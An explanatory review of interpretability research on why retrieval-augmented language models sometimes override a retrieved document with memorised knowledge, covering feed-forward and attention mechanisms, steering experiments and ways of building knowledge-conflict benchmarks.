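# How feed-forward layers override retrieved text with knowledge stored in training

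## What feed-forward layers do when a model answers from retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented generation uses a language model to answer questions from documents. A search system finds relevant passages, a program adds them to the prompt, and the model generates an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described this as combining two memories. The parametric memory is what the model's weights, or parameters, retain from training. The other memory is external text, which people can correct without any further training. Their systems achieved the best results to date on three question-answering tasks.

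*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) divides the process into retrieval, generation and the integration of outside knowledge with the model's own. Integration can fail even when retrieval succeeds. Huang, Liu and colleagues point out in *ParamMute* (2025) that a model may contradict or ignore an accurate, highly relevant passage.

*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked when the right-to-buy scheme began and answers 1979, although the document in its prompt gives 1980. The scheme lets tenants of British public housing buy their homes at a discount. The document is correct, since Parliament created the legal right in the Housing Act 1980. Margaret Thatcher, whose government passed the Act, took office in May 1979, so text about the policy tends to mention both years, which may be why the model answers 1979.

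Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are made up of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Ma and colleagues attribute the override to the feed-forward layers. In their account, the attention heads bring in 1980 from the document, and certain feed-forward layers deep in the model then replace it with the memorised year. Other explanations are that the choice between the two years happens in the attention heads, or that some earlier signal determines it.

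### The residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest setting the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and starts again. If each year were a single token, the model would answer 1979 exactly when 1979 had the highest logit at the position just before the answer. (Many models split a year into several tokens, and then the contest takes place at the first token where the two years differ.)

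A transformer computes these logits in a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, often several thousand numbers long. Every layer adds two things to it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + u_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the sum of what that layer's attention heads add, and $u_l$ is what its feed-forward layer adds. Such an addition is usually called a write. An attention head takes information from the stream at one token position and writes it into the stream at another. A feed-forward layer (also called the FFN or MLP) works on one position at a time and has no access to the others, so only attention can carry "1980" from the document to the position where the model produces its answer. The feed-forward layer still responds to the document indirectly, because its input is the stream after the heads have written to it.

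Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out much of this account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, mainly by studying toy models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They reported much less success in understanding the feed-forward layers of full-sized models. Large models also add each layer's output to a running sum, but knowing this does not establish what the feed-forward outputs contain.

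After the last layer, the model rescales the final state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. Because the final state is a sum, the logits are approximately a sum as well:

$$z \approx W_U h_0 + \sum_l W_U a_l + \sum_l W_U u_l$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, before any layer has run. Each write therefore raises or lowers the logit of each token by some amount. The sum is approximate because of the rescaling, and it counts only direct effects: a write also changes the input to every later layer, which may then write something different.

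As an invented example of how an override could happen, suppose the document's answer is 1980, the memory answer is 1979, and the running totals after attention are 12 for 1980 and 10 for 1979. A late feed-forward layer then adds 4 to 1979 and 1 to 1980. The totals become 14 for 1979 and 13 for 1980, so the model answers 1979. It would also answer 1979 if the layer left the total for 1979 unchanged and subtracted 3 from the total for 1980. The output is the same in both cases, but in the first the feed-forward layer supplies the memory answer. In the second it only lowers the total for the document's answer, so 1979 must have come from somewhere else.

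"Overwriting" is a loose word for either case, because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace what is in it. Elhage and colleagues note that information, once added, persists unless another layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read. Without such deletion, a later write can only outweigh an earlier one.

### The logit lens

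The logit lens uses the same arithmetic to inspect a model's intermediate states, and it takes little compute. A model normally applies the rescaling and $W_U$ only to its final state. The logit lens applies them to an intermediate state, which gives the logits as if the model had stopped at that layer. Applying it after every layer at the answer position shows how the ranking of possible answers changes. For example, 1980 might rank 400th after layer 10, first after layer 22 and second at the end. Researchers also apply the lens to a single write to see which tokens' logits it raises.

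The lens works as well as it does because all layers add to one shared vector, so training tends to leave the coordinates similar from one layer to the next. Its readings are still approximate, and often nonsense in early layers. Ma and colleagues used the lens to follow the document's answer through the layers, which led them to the feed-forward layers.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

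In its classic form a feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, took up an observation that this has almost the same form as a memory built from pairs of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The input $x$ is the residual stream at one position, rescaled. Each key $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, and each value $v_i$ is the matching row of the second. The layer compares $x$ with every key by taking a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The function $f$ turns each dot product into a coefficient. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The layer then multiplies each value by its coefficient and writes the sum of the results to the residual stream.

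A key detects a pattern, and its value is what the layer writes when the pattern is present. For example, a key might respond to a question about when a British housing policy began, and its value might raise the logit of 1979. A real lookup combines many pairs. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input gave a non-zero coefficient to between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the combined output was not the top token of any single value in it.

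The full formula also has bias terms, which are constants the layer adds regardless of the input. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them and gives the usual number of key-value pairs as four times the length $d$ of the residual-stream vector. With that many pairs, the two feed-forward matrices have $8d^2$ parameters per layer, compared with $4d^2$ for attention. Feed-forward layers therefore hold about two-thirds of the parameters, which makes them a natural place to look for stored facts.

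Many current models use a gated version, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing and changing models' internals. A third matrix supplies a second score for each pair, and the coefficient is the product of the two scores. This matters for overrides because a gated coefficient, unlike a ReLU one, can be negative, so the layer can subtract a value vector as well as add it.

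### How the idea of stored facts developed

Geva and colleagues first studied what the keys respond to. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled ten keys from each layer, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that gave each key its highest coefficients. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while keys in the upper layers responded more often to subject matter, such as television shows.

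In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for individual facts in BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a gap. A neuron here is one key-value pair, and its activation is the coefficient. They raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded. They kept the neurons that scored high across many wordings of the same fact, about four per fact on average. Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons contribute to the answer, but weaker evidence that they store the fact,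 since on average most of the probability remained when they were set to zero.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which, like today's chatbots, predicts the next token. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts Seattle. In the second, random noise added to the subject's tokens damages the prediction. The third run keeps the noise but restores selected internal states to their values from the first run, and the researchers measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention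 outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues then altered the weights of a single feed-forward layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Researchers dispute how much either result reveals about where a fact is stored.

In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward effect appeared at the subject's name, in the middle of the sentence, while attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the answer emerges. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers then copies them to the end. If that is right, a feed-forward layer could retrieve 1979 first, and attention could then carry it to the answer position, just as it carries 1980. A late feed-forward layer writing 1979 over the document's answer at the final position would be a different mechanism, and evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

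Geva and colleagues compared the top-ranked token in the residual stream before and after each feed-forward layer's write. In the vast majority of cases, the top token stayed the same. When it changed, it rarely became the feed-forward layer's own top token, and usually became a third token that neither the layer nor the earlier stream had ranked first. They conjectured that a layer may veto the current top token. Their text was ordinary Wikipedia prose with no contradictory document, so the result can't rule out overrides. But it suggests that a single layer replacing the stream's answer with its own is a less likely mechanism than a veto or several writes that add up.

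Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemoryLLM* that the early evidence came from small models and relied on hand annotation. They add that it's hard to tell what any key is matching, because the input to a feed-forward layer mixes everything earlier layers have written. They trained models of up to a billion parameters whose feed-forward layers receive only the current token, not the output of attention. In these models, the feed-forward layers mattered more for recall tasks than for reasoning tasks, which supports the idea that they can store knowledge. But such a layer would produce the same output for a given token whatever the document contained, while in an ordinary model the document can change which keys match.

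### Override and other failures

A model's stored knowledge is, in practice, what it can state from its weights alone. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts in code generation and other tasks, defines this precisely by splitting the prompt into a context and a query. The stored answer is the model's response to the query without the context, and a knowledge conflict exists when the context contradicts that answer. *Task Matters* (2025) distinguishes this kind of conflict from contradictions among the retrieved passages and from inconsistency within the stored knowledge.

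The retrieved context is the set of documents in the prompt. The context answer is the one those documents support, and the memory answer is the one the model gives without them. An override occurs when the model gives the memory answer although the retrieved context supports a different one, whether or not the context is correct. If the document had misprinted the year as 1908 and the model had correctly answered 1980 from memory, that would also be an override.

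Several other outcomes are easy to confuse with an override when only the final answer is visible. The first row of the table below is the case from Ma and colleagues, and the other rows are invented variations on it.

| Answer without the document | Date in the document | Answer with the document | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | 1980 | 1979 | Override |
| 1979 | 1980 | 1980 | The model followed the context |
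| 1979 | 1980 | 1985 | Some other error, such as a misreading |
| 1979 | none | 1979 | Memory filled a gap; there was no conflict |
| No consistent answer | 1980 | 1983 | Invention or misreading; there was no memory answer to prefer |
| No consistent answer | none | 1983 | Invention |

Researchers often call all of these failures "hallucination". A common division separates output that contradicts the source from output that can't be verified from any source, but it doesn't distinguish overrides from misreadings, since both contradict the source. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests separately for the failure in the last row, where a model fabricates a value that the supplied document doesn't contain.

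Which remedies can work also depends on whether the model has a stored answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, showed this for questions asked without documents. They sorted the wrong answers of three models by whether the model could otherwise produce the right one, then added a line to the prompt asking for factual and precise answers. The extra line corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors where the model had the knowledge, depending on the model and the test, and at most 3.2% where it didn't. In the recoverable errors, the stored answer was correct and the model failed to give it, which is roughly the reverse of the right-to-buy case. The same sorting is useful for overrides, since weakening the layers that supply a stored answer can help only if the model has one.

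## Four explanations of why stored knowledge wins

At least four mechanisms could explain why a model answers 1979 when its document gives 1980. Feed-forward layers may add too much support for 1979, or they may lower the logit of 1980. Third, attention heads may determine the answer, with some carrying 1980 from the document to the answer position and others carrying 1979 from memory. Fourth, a signal in the residual stream may select copying or recall before either year has a high logit, and later layers then write the corresponding answer.

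Each explanation leads to different expectations about what a researcher should see and which repair should work.

| Explanation | What the logits should show | What should bring back 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward layers support 1979 | 1980 leads until late feed-forward writes raise 1979 | Weakening those writes |
| Feed-forward layers suppress 1980 | 1980 leads until late feed-forward writes push it down, and the runner-up wins | Weakening those writes, or only their effect on 1980 |
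| Attention heads decide | The heads' own writes favour 1979, or bring in too little of 1980 | Weakening the heads that carry memory, or strengthening those that carry context |
| An earlier signal selects copying or recall | A middle layer already differs between the two outcomes, while both years still have low logits | Changing that signal and leaving the later layers alone |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same override. For instance, a selection signal might strengthen certain attention heads, and feed-forward layers might then amplify what those heads output.

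### Support and suppression in one feed-forward write

The logits in this example are invented. Just before a late feed-forward layer, 1980 has a logit of 2.0 and 1979 has a logit of 1.0, so the model would answer correctly if it stopped there. The layer then subtracts 0.6 from the logit for 1980 and adds 1.4 to the logit for 1979.

| | 1980 | 1979 | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the layer | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
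| The layer's write | −0.6 | +1.4 | −2.0 |
| After the layer | 1.4 | 2.4 | −1.0 |

The margin is the logit of the context answer, 1980, minus the logit of its strongest rival, 1979. It falls by 2.0 because the write raises the logit of 1979 by 1.4 and lowers the logit of 1980 by 0.6, so both feed-forward explanations apply to a single write. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of 1980 would drop from 73% to 27%.

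The support matters more than the suppression here. It would be enough on its own for 1979 to win, by 2.4 to 2.0, while the suppression alone would leave 1980 ahead, by 1.4 to 1.0.

The split between support and suppression also depends on the reference point. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same number to every token's logit changes nothing. Suppose this layer adds 1.4 to the average token in the vocabulary. Relative to that average, 1979 gains nothing and 1980 loses 2.0, so the same write looks like pure suppression. A claim that a layer raises or lowers an answer therefore needs a stated reference point, such as the whole vocabulary or other plausible years. The margin avoids this problem because a constant added to every logit cancels out.

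Over many questions, support and suppression should produce different mistakes. Support for the memory answer should produce that specific answer, while suppression alone would produce whichever answer ranked second. Ma and colleagues' account fits support better, but suppression could give the same result if 1979 already ranked second.

### How a stored fact reaches the answer position

All four explanations need an account of how 1979 reaches the answer position. The usual account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) and is close to what Meng and colleagues proposed. As Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Competition of Mechanisms*, early feed-forward layers add related attributes to the state at the subject's tokens, and late attention heads select the relevant one and write it at the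 last position. If 1979 arrives this way, the wrong year comes from feed-forward layers, but an experiment that examined only the answer position would trace it only to the attention heads.

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the connections that recall depends on by deleting connections between components one at a time and keeping those whose loss hurt the prediction. In GPT-2 Medium, keeping fewer than 10% of the connections preserved over 70% of the original performance. When the model completed "The official language of France is", the word "French" emerged after a feed-forward layer roughly three-quarters of the way through, and later layers mostly made it more probable. A late feed-forward layer that makes 1979 more probable might therefore be retrieving it, or just reinforcing an answer that was already forming.

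Attention heads can also hold facts themselves. One head in GPT-2 small maps countries to their capitals, according to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). Its weights produced some correct capitals even from the initial vector for a country's name, before any layer had processed it. An answer from memory that arrives through attention may therefore not have come from a feed-forward layer.

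Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed work on the order of events in *From Parameters to Answers*. They distinguish routing, which is information about which fact to retrieve, from content, which is the fact itself. In their main example, they asked a small Qwen model questions such as which continent Kenya is in. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of the question, subtracted the state for the same question about China, and removed the part that distinguished one continent from another. The remaining direction specified the country. Reversing it changed both the answer and the continent information in later layers.

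In Qwen, this routing direction first grew stronger, then began to affect the answer while the content was still forming. A separate test of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models put two countries in each question. In later layers, the answer depended less on routing but continued to depend on content. However, the two stages partly overlapped in Gemma, and Wei and colleagues found no sustained range of layers in Llama where routing mattered.

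No document contradicted the stored answer in these questions, so the results describe recall without a conflict. They do suggest that timing matters for a repair, because an early intervention might prevent the model from recalling 1979, while a later one has to remove or outweigh the recalled answer.

### Heads that carry context and heads that carry memory

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for Poland's capital. They paired every country with every wrong capital, which produced 62,992 prompts. They then applied the logit lens to each attention head's output and compared the logits of the two cities to see which answer the head raised more.

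Researchers picked one of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, one that favoured the memorised city, and multiplied its value vectors (the information it moves) by −0.7. The model then gave the context city 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and the memorised city 4% of the time, down from 43%.

Multiplying by a negative number reverses what the head writes, so a head that used to make the memorised city more likely now makes it less likely. The experiment is good evidence that this one head can determine the answer, but weaker evidence about how much it contributes when the model runs unmodified.

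Making memorised answers more common was harder. Amplifying the same head raised their share only from 43% to 50%, and Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough when the facts are in feed-forward layers. The head also seems specific to geography. The tokens its weights most strongly promote are largely place names, and on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements on many subjects, the same intervention made both context and memorised answers less common.

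Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked at whole groups of heads. In GPT-2 XL, removing late feed-forward writes had little or no effect on the prediction, while removing attention writes at the last token in middle and late layers had a large one. They then blocked the last token's attention to particular words in prompts that gave a false capital for a country. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the memory answer more probable, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same false sentence made it less probable. The model was apparently using the document's mention of the country to retrieve the real capital, so a relevant passage can help trigger the stored answer.

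To score individual heads, Jin and colleagues used path patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record what every head writes.
2. Run it on a version with a placeholder in place of the false capital, and record the heads again.
3. Run the normal prompt once more with all heads frozen at their recorded outputs, except for one head, which gets its output from the placeholder run.

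A head's score is the change in the gap between the two answers when that head's output is altered. The procedure freezes the heads but not the feed-forward layers, so the score can include the effects of any resulting changes in later feed-forward layers.

Their fix, PH3, sets the heads that oppose the desired answer to zero. On the capitals test, removing one set of heads raised the average share of context answers in eight models from 50.3% to 88.8%, and removing another raised the share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. The closest case to a real override is Llama 2 7B with the false capital in a document-style passage. That model gave the memory answer 95.5% of the time and the context answer 4.0% of the time. Removing heads raised the share of context answers to 73.4%. This is the best evidence for the attention explanation among these studies, because the model clearly favored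 stored knowledge before the heads were removed. On ordinary questions with five retrieved passages, recall of correct answers improved much less, by 6.2% on average.

Jin and colleagues also tried prompts that contained both the true capital and a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the true capital in 97.6% of cases, but it now copied the name from the prompt instead of retrieving it through the country. In the running example, a passage on the right-to-buy scheme might well mention both years. A model that copied the wrong one, 1979, from the passage would then seem to be answering from memory.

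### Heads that suppress copying

Ortu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and applied the same approach to Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-2, two attention heads accounted for about 70% of the push towards the memory answer, "Apple" in this example. Both attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its logit rather than raising that of "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of memory answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, the researchers raised it from 30% to 50% using three heads.

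Attention heads can therefore do what the suppression explanation attributes to feed-forward layers. When the logit of 1980 falls late in the model, a researcher can't tell which of the two caused the fall without separating the attention writes from the feed-forward ones.

Ortu and colleagues made that separation and found that attention blocks contributed more than feed-forward blocks to the gap between the answers. But this is weak evidence about overrides, because the context answer won 96% of the time in GPT-2, so the averages mostly describe those cases. Late feed-forward layers that usually boosted the context answer slightly could still have opposed it in the other 4%.

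They also found that models gave the memory answer more often when the two candidate words were similar in meaning, as 1979 and 1980 are. Among the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B did so almost 45% of the time.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of this work but interpreted it differently. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the two GPT-2 heads suppress only false statements, strengthening them should not reduce accuracy on these prompts. But with the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time, and so did Pythia. These heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is right, as McDougall and colleagues had earlier argued for one of them.

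They also noticed that in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the correct answer, as "Apple A5" contains the name of its maker. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the correct answer in 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the rest, where it often produced neither candidate. Much of what had looked like recall was copying from the subject's name in the prompt. The same check in Pythia showed a smaller gap. When the name didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads raised correct answers from about 30% to about 40%, so the larger model was probably doing some real recall.

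Copy suppression could still produce an override. If 1979 is already the second most likely answer, a head that lowers the score of 1980 can make 1979 the top answer without containing any information about housing policy. Weakening that head should then help, unless the model needs it to avoid copying mistakes elsewhere.

### Heads that do both

Increasing evidence suggests that "context heads" and "memory heads" do not have fixed roles. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the context answer when the answer was a location and the memory answer when it was a language. Its average effect over the dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

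Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that attention heads' roles also change with the form of the document. They removed heads from a Gemma model one at a time, first with a single false sentence in the prompt and then with a coherent false paragraph. Of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in the single-sentence test, two decreased it when removed in the paragraph test. For one of them, the change in probability went from +0.13 to −0.17. A head's output depends on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so the same weights can raise the probability of either the context answer or the stored one.

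This also makes it hard to combine interventions. In one test, the memory answer that Li and colleagues wanted to promote had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later heads, so those heads may behave differently than they did when tested individually.

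Their method, JuICE, handles this by running the model twice. The first run records the normal outputs of a few chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. Across five tests where the model was supposed to follow the context, JuICE raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy from 43.4% to 66.8%. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in each passage with a different one, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 35.3%, so the model still failed on almost two-thirds of the questions. Either the method misses some of the relevant heads, or something other than attention heads is keeping the model from following the passage.

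### A signal that selects copying or recall

Which source the model uses could depend simply on which of the competing heads writes more. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a separate signal that determines the source. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. They fine-tuned the model until it followed these instructions reliably, then compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction.

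Copying attention outputs at the last token from one prompt's run into the other's switched the answer, and copying only those from layers 12 to 16 was enough in both directions. When the switch was towards the context, the context answer still had a low probability until after layer 24. This is the main evidence that the middle layers carry a choice of source and that later layers turn that choice into a particular word.

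Minder and colleagues then searched for a single direction at layer 16 that would control the choice. If $u$ is a vector of length one that points in this direction and $h$ is the state at the last token, the intervention is

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

The second term removes whatever amount of $u$ the state contains, and the third adds a fixed amount $c$. Minder and colleagues used $c = 6$ to select the context and $c = -6$ to select memory. Without the instruction in the prompt, the fine-tuned model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the original chat model, which had not had this fine-tuning. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

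The experiments don't establish that an ordinary override happens when this signal has the wrong value. The researchers found the direction by contrasting explicit instructions, and a retrieval system doesn't normally tell its model to ignore the documents. A more direct test would measure $u^\top h$ in prompts without such instructions and check whether it predicts which prompts end in an override. In the search for important layers, the researchers replaced only attention outputs, so they could not tell whether feed-forward layers help compute the signal or respond to it later.

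Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a related vector without fine-tuning. They wrote pairs of sentences that contained the same wrong answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one sentence placed it in the Americas and the other mentioned the Americas as a source of garden seeds. Models tend to copy the answer from the relevant sentence but not from the irrelevant one. The researchers subtracted the average state for relevant sentences from the average for irrelevant ones. Adding the resulting vector should push a model towards recall, and subtracting it should push the model towards copying.

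Inducing copying was much easier than inducing recall. Subtracting three times the vector induced copying at any of the positions that Farahani and colleagues tried, with little loss of fluency. Inducing recall required adding thirty times the vector, worked only at the tokens of the wrong answer in the document, and made the output noticeably less fluent. At best, this restored the true answer for 66% of the questions from one benchmark in Gemma 2 2B, but for only 25% in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. When it worked, attention to the wrong answer fell and attention to the subject rose. The changes in feed-forward writes were small and statistically weak.

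This asymmetry may help with fixing overrides, because the fix requires the model to copy. Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a single head. But the copying test in *To Copy or Not to Copy* didn't involve overrides. It put the wrong answer into vague sentences such as "Official logs include the … entry", which offer no evidence for that answer. Making a model copy an unsupported word may be easier than, or at least different from, making it answer from a document that contradicts its stored knowledge.

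The two studies' results also conflict on where a selection signal can act. Farahani and colleagues could not restore recall by changing the last token, and concluded that the model was already relying on the context by then. Minder and colleagues changed only the last token and could switch the answer in either direction. They used larger models and trained their direction specifically to flip the answer, and either choice could explain the conflict.

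### Why training might divide the work

Chen, Bruna and Bietti, in work on distributional associations and in-context reasoning, attribute the division of labour between layers to training, during which feed-forward layers come to hold frequent associations and attention learns to use the context. The structure of a transformer makes this plausible. If "right to buy" and 1979 appear together in many training texts, a model can reduce its errors by raising the probability of 1979 whenever the state at one position indicates that policy. A feed-forward layer can do that with a fixed key and a fixed value. But when a model copies a date from a document, the date and its position vary from one text to the next, so the model has to find the right token and move it, which only attention can do.

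On this account, frequent facts should be the hardest to displace. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country appeared in Pythia's training data. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the capital it had memorised instead of the one in the prompt. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, also gave memorised answers more often, starting with the most common countries.

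They also found that models were less likely to answer with a false capital from the prompt if that city was itself common in the training data, so Beijing was harder to insert than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. A strong association between Poland and Warsaw doesn't explain why it matters which wrong city the prompt gives. The frequency effect also disappeared when Yu and colleagues reversed their one memory head. In that model, frequent facts therefore seem to influence the answer largely through attention, even if feed-forward layers store them.

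Li and colleagues go further and show mathematically that an override needs no feed-forward layers. They analyse a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and nothing else between its input and output. It has two tasks. In one it must recall the fact that belongs to a subject, and in the other it must notice that a trigger word has appeared before and repeat the word that followed it. They prove that the second head can serve both tasks at once, and that in a simplified setting ordinary training produces such a head. If a prompt sets up both tasks together, the model gives the stored fact when

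$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and copies from the prompt otherwise. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the head's attention scores for the word to copy and for the subject, and the exponentials come from the softmax that turns scores into attention. $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths with which the head then writes the copied word and the stored fact. If the head attends to both equally, the stored fact wins whenever $C_4$ is larger than $C_3$. All four values depend on training, including how many examples of each task the model has seen, so a heavily practised fact could win this contest inside a single attention head.

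## Building a test in which memory and evidence disagree

To compare these explanations, a researcher needs questions on which the document contradicts what the model has stored. The usual procedure for building such a test has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times without any document.
2. Keep the question only if most of the answers agree. The majority answer is the memory answer.
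3. Ask again with a document that supports a different answer, the context answer.
4. Record whether the model gives the context answer, the memory answer or something else.

Suppose the model answers the right-to-buy question with 1979 in four of five attempts without a document. The researcher then adds the passage that gives 1980 and asks again. If the model still answers 1979, that counts as an override. The passage shouldn't mention 1979, because the model could then have copied the date from it.

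### Eliciting a stable memory answer

Huang and colleagues asked their model each question five times, requesting a short answer with supporting evidence, and kept the question if at least three answers agreed. They kept 85% of the questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, but only 30% of those from NewsQA, probably because many NewsQA questions are about details of a single news story.

Asking the question in the same words each time detects only variation from random sampling. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes how a model can also hold inconsistent knowledge, which shows up when someone rephrases the question. Varying the wording across the five attempts would test for both. Another measure is semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing and high when their meanings vary.

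A strict filter for stability may remove some of the questions where documents are least likely to change a model's answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and a model's memory should also be least consistent on these facts. Reporting how many questions the filter removed, and of what kind, would help readers judge this effect.

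Some models decline to answer without a document, which leaves no memory answer to test. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on documents that change over time, Claude often said it lacked the information when it had no document.

Researchers also have to repeat the elicitation for every model. *ReCon* (2026) notes that different models can answer the same question differently when given no documents, so a passage that contradicts one model's memory may agree with another's.

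### Swapping the answer in a real passage

The easiest way to create a conflict is to edit a passage that already answers the question. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used software to find questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. They replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another name or value. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. NQ-Swap applies this method to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages.

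The rest of the passage still describes the original answer, which may make a model less likely to use the new one. The researchers graded a sample by hand and judged 84% of ordinary swaps grammatical, against 98% of unedited passages. As a control, they also replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This creates no conflict, yet their model gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of those answers, 40% were variants of the original answer that strict matching had missed.

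Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. Those answers show that the model could read the passage, but not that it knew the answers beforehand, because the researchers didn't also ask the questions without documents.

### Writing a passage around a false answer

A language model can also write the whole passage. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced ConFiQA, which has three sets of 6,000 questions. They had GPT-4 write a description of a well-known person or thing that included a true fact, then replaced that fact with a false one throughout, including aliases and grammatical variants. In one set, each question is about a single false fact. In another, each question takes two to four steps of reasoning, one of which relies on a false fact. In the last, every step relies on a false fact. For instance,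 a passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States, and the question is who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen.

ConFiQA assumes that models have learned its original facts because those facts concern popular subjects. Researchers using it to study overrides should therefore still elicit each model's answers from memory.

For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong answer to a school science question, for example that wood is magnetic. Only 1,000 of the benchmark's 4,900 items are of this kind. The others use documents that lack the answer or contradict each other, which doesn't set a document against memory. The science questions are multiple-choice with three to five options, so a model that guessed would sometimes pick the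 answer the fabricated evidence supports.

Models seem much more likely to accept a passage that contradicts their memory when it is convincing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues attributed much of the resistance to contradictory text in earlier tests to crude swaps, and found that strong models readily accepted contradictory evidence when it was coherent. A high override rate on a swapped dataset may therefore partly measure how well the model detects bad editing.

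### Finding conflicts that already exist

A researcher can avoid fabrication by finding questions that the model gets wrong and a real document gets right, as in the right-to-buy case. Huang and colleagues built CoFaithfulQA this way from six question-answering datasets. After the five-attempt vote, two other models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, acted as judges and compared each memory answer with the passage and the reference answer. A question counted as a conflict only if both judges found one. Human annotators agreed with the judges on 90.4% of the 900 examples they checked.

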